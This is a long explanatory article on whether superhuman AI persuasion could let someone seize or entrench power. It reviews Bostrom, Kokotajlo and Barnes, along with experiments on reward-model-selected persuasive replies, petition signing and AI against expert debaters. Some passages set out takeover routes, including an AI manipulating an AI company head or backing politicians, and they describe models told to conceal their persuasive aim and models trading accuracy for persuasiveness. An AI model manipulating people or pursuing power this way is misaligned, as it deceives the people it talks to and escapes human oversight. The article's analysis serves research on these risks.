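# Superhuman persuasion as a way to seize or hold power

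## What superhuman persuasion means and why it might give power

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, intends or does through communication, without force or payment. Superhuman persuasion means doing this better than the most skilled humans can under the same conditions. In current debates the persuader is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually a language model that converses in text or speech. Politicians, advertisers, preachers and generals depend on persuasion, so a machine that did it better than any of them might shift political power towards whoever controlled it. People who study AI disagree widely about how much power it would give.

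Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. It overlaps with persuasion, since lying is also a form of communication. Deception normally implies an intention to mislead, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a definition that avoids this problem by counting any AI output as deception if it is false or leaves people with false beliefs, regardless of what happens inside the system. This makes deception easier to observe, but it counts honest errors as well as strategic lies.

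### Narrow systems and the objection to them

The worry about persuasion matters most for the proposal that developers stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and build other kinds of AI instead. AGI, which several leading companies are trying to build, would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made this proposal in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025). He argues that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Companies could still build systems that lack at least one of the three. These include narrow systems, which are very capable in one domain but not in most others, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also include passive "oracles" that only answer questions.

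*We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a forum essay, makes the optimistic case for this. Many specialised systems working with each other and with people could deliver almost everything that people hope for from AGI, and a system like AlphaFold has no model of the world with itself in it, so it would have no reason to seek power or protect itself. (Some researchers prefer specialisation for reasons unrelated to safety: *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, from 2026, treats human generality as an illusion and therefore a poor target for the field.)

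In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger and concedes that being a tool does not make something safe. The objection to narrow AI starts from the fact that a tool with no wishes of its own can still serve its owner's. If one narrow skill gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take lasting control over rivals, a world that had avoided AGI could still end up under somebody's permanent rule. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* sets a higher bar, complete world domination, and adds that the advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Capturing one national government falls well short of that bar, though the difference may matter little to the people living under that government.

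Persuasion is a natural candidate for such a skill because a persuader can use the skills of the people it persuades. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people (getting them to do what they otherwise would not) from power to do things in the world. Someone with enough power over people also gains power to do things in the world, since others will drive tanks and sign decrees for them. Bales also allows that an AI system could be strong enough in some respects to seize power but weak enough in others to still need human labour. A system that was superhuman only at persuasion would fit that description.

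### How the claim developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known early form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help it escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wished. Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system that merely beat the world's best debater would not qualify. He also thought that one strong skill could produce others. An AI that excelled at AI research could build itself social skills, and one that excelled at manipulation could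 presumably persuade human researchers to improve it.

For Bostrom, manipulation was one faculty of a mind that had many. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, asked what would happen if the faculty arrived without the mind. The essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk hosts, describes six kinds of tool:

- software that analyses an audience in order to craft propaganda for it;
- feeds that select what people read;
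- chatbots;
- "coaches" that feed lines to a human persuader;
- drugs that make people suggestible;
- specially crafted inputs that convert other AI systems, though probably not humans.

Several of these already existed in weak form. The feeds, for instance, run on recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees, usually to maximise predicted engagement. Kokotajlo wrote that persuasion is "not an AGI-complete problem", meaning that developers could solve it without first solving general intelligence. But he expected slow progress, improving defences and only a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together. He still thought this decline was worth worrying about because it would come just when people had to make hard collective decisions.

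Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) tried to work out what strong persuasion would look like and whether it could come before AI that plans over long periods. One reason it might is that a persuader can learn from short conversations with quick feedback. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats with people earning $20 an hour. Today such training would be part of post-training, which shapes how a language model behaves after its first training on text.

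Barnes's test for "highly competent" persuasion starts by warning people that an AI may lie to them and show them fabricated video, then lets them talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them come to trust it above their other sources of information, and still do over the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. Barnes gave two milder possibilities 30% each: a companion that influences its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, and an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that its user lets it filter the news. Barnes called these figures "very made-up", and put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard one, that AI systems will pursue goals their makers never intended.

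The claim reached a much larger audience on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which had 3.7 million views. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about anyone using it to persuade. He described much of the world talking to one model that subtly convinces everybody of something nobody chose. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

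### Three claims under one name

Altman's post is about which of two abilities will arrive first. It doesn't specify how strong either will be, and readers have interpreted it in very different ways. An informal scale of "superpersuasion" from an online forum helps to distinguish these interpretations.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Changes minds on some subjects, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman |
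| 2. Ordinary human | Does as well as a friend with a strong motive or a very good salesman |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Gives people new goals, to the point where some devote their lives to a cause |
| 4a. Mass charisma | Has that strength with very many people at once, through a separate appeal to each |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Gets people to do some things wholly out of character, by means that seem inexplicable |
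| 5. Behavioural control | Gets people to do anything their bodies are capable of |

The weakest claim, which has no row of its own, is that AI persuades better than the best humans under the same conditions. Those conditions might be a ten-minute text chat with a stranger about tax policy, in which even a champion debater shifts opinion only a little. An AI that shifts it slightly more is superhuman by this definition but may still be far below level 3.

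A stronger claim is that AI could match the most charismatic leaders in history, or have the same effect on millions of people individually (levels 3 and 4a). Those leaders had years to work, organisations behind them, and often a population in crisis that was already looking for someone to follow. It's hard to say how much of their influence came from skill at persuading and how much from these circumstances, so it's equally hard to say what an AI with only the skill would achieve.

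Near-total control of behaviour (level 5, and to a lesser degree 4b) requires that some sequence of words, sounds or images could make a given person do nearly anything, and that a machine could find it. People argue for and against this mostly by analogy with hypnosis or with the odd inputs that make AI systems malfunction. An experiment in which a chatbot outperforms professional persuaders supports the weakest claim but is very little evidence for or against this one.

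### Measuring a persuasive effect

Experiments can settle the weakest claim because they measure persuasion. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 4,000 volunteers to talk to a chatbot that argues for a new tax, and the other half, the control group, to talk to the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards, 54% of the first group support the tax, compared with 50% of the control group. The persuasive effect is the average outcome among people exposed to the persuader minus the average outcome in the control group, here 54 − 50 = 4 percentage points (pp).

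Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so the gap between them comes from the chatbot, luck or both. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be 1 point or 7. A 4-point effect is a net change of 80 people, which could mean that 120 came round to the tax and 40 turned against it. Many studies ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. In those studies, a 4-point effect means that the average answer moved by 4 points, possibly without anybody switching sides.

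To show that the chatbot is superhuman, the researchers would need another group who talk to skilled human persuaders for the same length of time and through the same medium. If the humans moved people by 3 points and the chatbot by 4, and the study was large enough to rule out luck, the chatbot would have been more persuasive. To find out why, researchers look at features of the conversations, such as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation.

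All this measures what happens once somebody is listening. The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), treated opinion change as the product of two steps, receiving a message and accepting it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt)

People who are more likely to receive a political message tend to be less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they also know enough to reject the ones that clash with their loyalties. People who ignore politics might accept more messages, but few reach them. A campaign may therefore work best on people who pay moderate attention. Zaller added that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind most easily, which is a reason for some caution about opinions collected minutes after a persuasive chat.

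Experimenters more or less guarantee that people receive the message, usually by paying them to take part. Outside the laboratory, persuaders have to secure exposure themselves, where exposure means whether and how often a person receives the message. If 5% of voters have the conversation about the tax, and it moves them by the same 4 points, support across the electorate rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. Persuasive effects also fade over time, which is called decay. If half of the effect fades before polling day, 0.1 points remain. A cleverer chatbot improves acceptance but does not directly increase exposure, whereas the owner of a popular recommender system controls a good deal of exposure without writing any arguments.

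### Routes from persuasion to power

Winning votes is the most familiar route from persuasion to power. The arithmetic above applies here, with the effect compared to the margin of the race. If one candidate leads by one percentage point, a net switch of half a point of the electorate to the opponent produces a tie, so small effects can decide close elections. But a decisive strategic advantage requires more than winning an election, which gives the winner an office for a term and leaves courts, opponents and the next election in place.

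In a military coup, by contrast, few officers want to end up on the losing side, so each one's best choice depends largely on what they expect the others to do. This makes a coup close to a coordination game. A plotter may only need to create common knowledge that the coup is succeeding, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on, without converting the army to a cause. Someone who could shape those expectations for a few hours might accomplish more than someone who spent years changing people's convictions.

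The number of targets shrinks further if the aim is to win over a few key people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, proposes the head of an AI company as the obvious first target, since that person controls software that runs almost everywhere and a chat service with close to a billion users. Failing that, the essay suggests, an AI could advise several ambitious politicians at once and put its effort behind whichever of them got ahead. It argues that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough because people have taken over countries with only human abilities. It also reports a friend's reply that power is a roughly efficient market, in which other people notice a new trick and push back. Average effects in percentage points are of little use when there are so few targets, because success depends on whether these particular people, who have advisers, rivals and reasons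 for suspicion, will do a particular thing.

Persuasion can also help someone who already rules to entrench their power, or make it hard to remove, by keeping a population or an elite compliant. Barnes had this route in mind when warning of "stable authoritarianism". To stay in office, every ruler needs the support of a group called the winning coalition, which can range from a handful of generals and officials to a large share of the voters. Ideologies have always lost followers because parents and teachers pass them on imperfectly and because facts contradict them. An AI that people consult every day could reduce both kinds of loss by keeping existing believers from drifting away, without having to convert anyone.

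## Language models trained to persuade, and whether persuasion is one narrow skill

Superhuman persuasion could undo the case for narrow AI only if someone could build it without building AGI first. The best evidence on whether that is possible comes from experiments that *Science* published in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, examines whether a language model's persuasiveness comes from its size, its training, its instructions, or what it knows about the person it is talking to. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

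### The Science experiments

Between December 2024 and May 2025 the team ran three experiments on paid British adults recruited online. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, wrote a few lines explaining their view, chatted with a model told to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. In total, 42,357 different people took part. The usual headline figure of 76,977 counts people again for each additional experiment they joined.

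The 19 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the largest on the market at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. On average, across everything the team tried, a chat moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points relative to a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

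Conversations were also more persuasive than written messages. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 pp more. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* experiments were much larger, so their result is probably more reliable.

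### How a model learns which reply to send

The study's attempt to train models specifically to persuade is the part that matters most for narrow AI. The method that worked has four steps.

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's ratings.
2. It trained a second copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from a conversation broken off at any point, how far the person's opinion would end up moving. This copy is the reward model.
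3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn (12 in the second experiment, 20 in the third).
4. The reward model scored all the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

If h is the conversation so far and r₁, …, rₖ are the candidates, the rule is:

reply sent = the rᵢ with the highest score R(h, rᵢ)

Suppose a participant objects that a new tax would drive businesses abroad. One possible reply might sympathise, another might cite a country where businesses stayed, and a third might change the subject to hospitals. The reward model, trained on thousands of similar exchanges, estimates which reply tends to come before a large shift in opinion, and the system discards most of the others. This selection does not change how the persuading model writes.

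This added 2.3 percentage points to a baseline of 7.3 across two open models from Meta's Llama family, whose weights anyone can download. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop. In the study's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues put its rise at roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model that was among the best available at the time.

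The team also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that some people in those conversations changed their minds because they were easy to persuade, so the models may have learned to copy replies that had little to do with the result.

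On the big companies' own models, the reward model added only 0.6 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the best of 12 is hardly better than the others. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because it only compared replies written under the same instructions.

None of this took much data. Beth Barnes's 2021 estimate implies a price of about $3.30 per conversation. At that price, the 56,283 conversations used to build the reward model would have cost under $200,000.

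### Size, instructions and personal data

| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.50 pp |
| Reward model, on open models | +2.32 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 pp |
| Ten times more computing power in a model's first training | +1.59 pp |
| Reward model, on the companies' own models | +0.63 pp |
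| Personalisation | +0.43 pp |

The return to size is logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in computing power buys the same number of points:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 3.2 pp, which is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. As far as outsiders know, those versions were the same size and differed only in their post-training. Among models that the team had given identical chat training, the slope was a little steeper, at 1.83 pp per tenfold increase. At that rate, the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive by as much as an 18-fold increase in training compute would have.

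Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 percentage points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. So having the biggest model doesn't guarantee having the most persuasive one. That is mildly reassuring about concentration of power, but it also means more people might be able to build a strong persuader.

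Personalisation had much less effect than its reputation suggests. The team gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written explanation, and in later experiments also details such as their age, education, party and trust in AI. No version added more than 1 percentage point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring messages. If the same arguments move most people by similar amounts, a large store of personal data doesn't help much in deciding what to say to them, though it may help in deciding whom to contact.

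Instructions made more difference. Telling a model to present plenty of facts raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 pp. Techniques that psychologists have developed for human persuaders, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values or drawing the listener out before arguing, did worse than no technique at all. The pattern across all eight sets of instructions was that persuasion rose with claim density, by about 0.3 pp per additional claim. (Claim density is also the leading explanation for AI's lead over human experts.)

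However, claim density doesn't obviously explain what the reward model learned. On the open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 percentage points per claim, those account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The per-claim rate comes from comparing instructions, so it may not carry over exactly, but the reward model seems to have mostly picked better replies, not just denser ones.

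### The loss of accuracy

Fact-checking software, validated against two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower in most of the conditions where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

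Falsehoods did not seem to persuade better than accurate claims. When the team told the largest Llama model to make things up, people's views moved no further than they did without that instruction. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the total number of claims was the same. This suggests that errors are a by-product of producing claims quickly. The Llama test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

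Finally, the team estimated how persuasive somebody could be by using every method at once. It used the rest of the data to identify the most promising combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data, then measured the effect in the 500 conversations that had used them. The average effect was 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or six or seven per conversation, were inaccurate.

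### Changing minds and getting signatures

A shift of 16 points on a rating scale is large by the standards of this research, but taking power eventually requires people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that tested whether AI could get people to take political action.

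Each participant talked for about seven minutes with one of the leading models of the day. The model had instructions to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, and not to reveal this aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. To be counted as signing, participants then had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign, and sign.

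The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). The models, instructions and some of the petitions changed in between, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more persuasive. In the first experiment, people also gave the campaign about 8p more of their bonus payment. The effect was weakest on the task that required the most effort, which was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money. People who had talked to the persuader averaged 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

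They then tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

These numbers are weak evidence on their own. The first result, from 15 data points, is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, and the second, from eight, with one of nearly 0.8. The strategies' effects on signatures also varied so little (from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points) that any correlation would have been hard to detect.

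Two other findings are more convincing. First, telling the model to give facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures. How much people said they had learned from a conversation also correlated strongly with the effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing. Second, opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Political campaigners similarly distinguish persuading voters from mobilising supporters, and generally treat the two as separate jobs.

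An instruction that let the model mix all the strategies as it saw fit worked best for getting signatures (23.7 pp). Getting people to plan when and how they would sign came second (21.2 pp), followed by leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6 pp).

It is hard to say how much of this effect comes from skill at persuasion. Signing a petition you already agree with takes a minute, and a good part of the effect may come from spending seven minutes hearing about the petition and then having the form in front of you. Neither experiment included a group who read a leaflet or talked to a human canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their effects were similar to or larger than those in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, though those studies varied a great deal.

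### Two earlier machines built for argument and negotiation

Before chatbots worked well, developers who wanted a machine to argue or negotiate had to build one specifically for that. Two of these systems are useful comparisons because each could do only the task it was built for.

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim et al., 2021) describes IBM's Project Debater, which took part in formal debates. One component searched around 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence about the motion. Another held general arguments that come up in many debates, such as that banning something creates a black market. Others prepared rebuttals and arranged the material into a speech. In February 2019 the system argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, before an audience in San Francisco. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, so Natarajan won. Yet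 58% of the audience said that the machine had done more to improve their knowledge, and only 20% said the same of him. The machine thus informed people better than its opponent but persuaded them less, although this was only one debate and, with support starting at 79%, the machine had little room to gain.

Meta's Cicero (2022) played *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players bargain in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. Meta trained Cicero's fairly small language model on messages from past games. A separate planning program predicted what every player would do, chose Cicero's moves and passed the plan to the language model, which wrote messages to fit. Over 40 online games against people who didn't know they were playing a machine, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

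Cicero's success seems to come mostly from its planner rather than from superhuman negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports two dozen further games between Cicero and human players. Cicero usually won, but it did so through strategy and had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

### Is persuasion one narrow skill?

The main evidence that persuasion is one narrow skill is the reward model. The team trained it on a single task, using short conversations with quick results, and it made a model that fits on a laptop as persuasive as one of the best in the world. The training didn't require the system to make long-term plans, pursue its own goals or improve at anything else. This supports Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 claim that developers could solve persuasion without first solving general intelligence.

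There are reasons to doubt that persuasion is one narrow skill, however. The small Llama model already moved people by about 6 percentage points before it was trained to persuade, so two-thirds of its final effect came from general training on a huge range of text. It could argue about rail fares, immigration and hospital waiting times because that training had covered all of them. Among models with identical chat training, larger ones with more general training persuaded better, which also suggests that broad knowledge matters.

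The comparison with a laptop is also a bit misleading. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and it read and scored 12 candidate replies at every turn. So the system that matched GPT-4o was a small model whose replies were chosen by a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people with limited computing power could use the same technique to build highly persuasive systems. They may well be right, especially if a small reward model would work nearly as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

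The petition results also raise doubt about whether persuasion is a single skill. If changing a sceptic's mind and getting a supporter to act need different methods, training for one may do little for the other. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, which pools earlier experiments, likewise concludes that developers need to evaluate a model's persuasiveness for each use rather than take it for granted. But one general model produced sizable effects on both opinions and signatures, with only its instructions changed between the two. This suggests that the skills are separate but that a general model has some of each.

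In these experiments, persuasion looks like a narrow layer of training on top of a broad system. A Llama model with a reward model attached can still write poems and code about as well as before, so a rule that allowed only narrow systems like AlphaFold or Cicero would exclude it.

Persuasive AI could be a worry even if persuasion isn't a narrow skill, as long as it can be built without AGI. Every component of these persuaders was available by the spring of 2025. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would probably allow them, because a chatbot that only answers the person in front of it has very little autonomy. The stronger objection to the worry is that a nine-minute chat shifted people by only 10 or 16 points on a scale, and most of that shift had disappeared a month later.

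### What a ten-minute chat leaves out

Taking or holding power usually involves campaigns, bargains and alliances that last for months. The method behind the reward model doesn't obviously extend to these, because it relied on tens of thousands of conversations, each with a result measured within minutes. Someone trying to win over a faction of a governing party gets one attempt, learns the result perhaps a year later, and has no control group. To do this well, a system would need to plan from a general understanding of people and institutions.

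Accuracy would also matter more. A participant in an online study has little reason to check the six or seven false claims they hear. A minister who heard false claims at the same rate over 20 meetings would hear about 135, and staff, rivals and journalists would catch some. A persuader in a long relationship also has to remember what it said months earlier and stay consistent with it, and it has to give compatible accounts to people who talk to each other. Training that rewards the largest shift in opinion by the end of one conversation does not reward either kind of consistency.

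Negotiation requires something to offer, and a system that is good only with words has no money, offices or votes to trade. It could make promises on behalf of its owner, but it would have to know what the other side wants, what they could get elsewhere, and whether they expect the owner to keep those promises. Cicero's planner handled a simplified version of this in a game with seven players, a fixed map and a short list of legal moves. In real politics, a system would also have to work out which moves are possible.

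A human could fill many of these gaps. A politician who already has a strategy, allies and favours to hand out could use a persuasive model to prepare for each conversation, much like the "coaches" in Kokotajlo's list of persuasion tools. Small advantages might then add up. If a plan needs five people to agree, and the politician has an even chance with each of them, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time, provided their decisions are independent. Raising each chance to 60% raises the total to about 8%, which is more than double but still leaves the plan likely to fail. The persuasive effect was also measured on paid volunteers who had nothing at stake, and it may not carry over to five people with a great deal to lose.

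## AI against expert human persuaders

The experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. Earlier head-to-head comparisons were inconclusive. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports 100 written debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The model's win rate was 51.2%, based on independent raters' votes, so it debated about as well as its opponents, though winning a debate doesn't necessarily mean changing anyone's mind.

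Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates, some against each other and some against GPT-4, and measured whether they changed their minds. When GPT-4 knew a participant's age, politics and similar details, it was more persuasive than the human opponents, who were ordinary volunteers. Without those details, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, later found a calculation error and withdrew their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them. They had also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and later results suggest this limit was important.

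### A contest with champions

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, made up of four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three measured opinions and the fourth measured donations to charity.

In the opinion experiments, participants from the paid-survey site Prolific rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, a chatbot that talked about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two took turns writing, typically for about 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the proposal again. The AI persuaders were leading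 models from four companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All of them followed the instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study, which were to use many facts.

The team tried to find skilled human persuaders and get them to try hard. It used a random sample of Prolific workers as a baseline. It also ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 other workers competed to change people's minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on the ten proposals everyone would argue for, so they could choose ones that suited them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

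| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
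| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The best performer in each of the three expert groups won £1,000, with smaller prizes for the next three. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. Someone half as persuasive as AI would have earned a bonus of £7.50, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

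AI moved people by about 13 points on average, and each of its leads has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. It led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially opposed a proposal, which matters for anyone hoping to convert opponents, although those people also had the most room to move.

No individual human clearly beat AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. These estimates are cautious because most persuaders had fewer than 20 conversations, so the statistical model pulled their scores towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three persuaders appeared significantly better than AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such scores if everyone were exactly as good as AI.

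The human experts differed surprisingly little in how persuasive they were. Debaters with an average of nine years' experience beat the tournament winners, who had been ordinary survey workers a month or so earlier, by about one point. Differences between individual debaters were too small to detect. Debaters train to impress judges in speech, and canvassers mostly work face to face, so neither group had spent years practising persuasion in short text chats with strangers. It's possible that nobody has, and that someone who had would close some of the gap with AI. It's also possible that human skill makes little difference in such chats.

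### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The second experiment was designed to narrow the gap by changing conditions for both the humans and the AI. On the human side, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and review their own past conversations, which the tool had marked to show how far each participant's opinion had moved. At any point in an old conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

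After this, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. Their total effect of 9.7 points was still the highest of any human group, and AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. About half of that drop came from the debaters' improvement, and the rest from AI doing slightly worse the second time. (The 6.0 uses AI's result from the first experiment only, while the 4.6 in the table uses its average across three experiments.)

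For the AI side, the researchers slowed some of the models down. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, whereas AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers made the constrained AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told it to write about as much as a debater would. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the team corrected them with a new target each day:

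target for remaining messages = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length to match (51 words), M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

The AI lost 4.2 points when it had to write as little and as slowly as a champion debater. This reduced its lead over the coached debaters to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Being about as persuasive as a champion debater is still impressive, but the result suggests that the AI's advantage doesn't come from finding better words.

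The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of speed, since it restricted both together. The website also slowed the human persuaders. To stop people from pasting in AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more than 54 words every 95 seconds. AI's lead may therefore be partly due to the humans having to compose everything from scratch.

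### Why more claims persuade, whether or not they are true

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the extra words and speed matter because they let AI fit in more facts. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the constrained AI. Participants also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much, and they found it more human.

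The same pattern holds across all 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, where the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Controlling for the number of claims leaves no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

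Because the relationship is logarithmic, each extra claim adds less than the one before. The *Science* experiments suggested about 0.3 points per extra claim, so making 25 fewer claims would have lost the AI 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2. The drop in this experiment implies about 2.6 points per doubling, so an AI that made 74 claims instead of 37 might gain only that much, and probably less, since people can read only so fast.

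One result fits the theory less well. The constrained AI made 12 claims per conversation but did no better than the coached debaters, who must have made only four or five, since their 54% increase came to just 1.6 extra claims. Extrapolating from the gap between the debaters and the unconstrained AI gives the constrained AI an expected lead of about 2 points, slightly more than the margin of error allows. Either humans persuade more with each claim, or the 90-second waits hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to facts. No one has yet varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed, so its link to persuasion remains a strong correlation with a plausible explanation.

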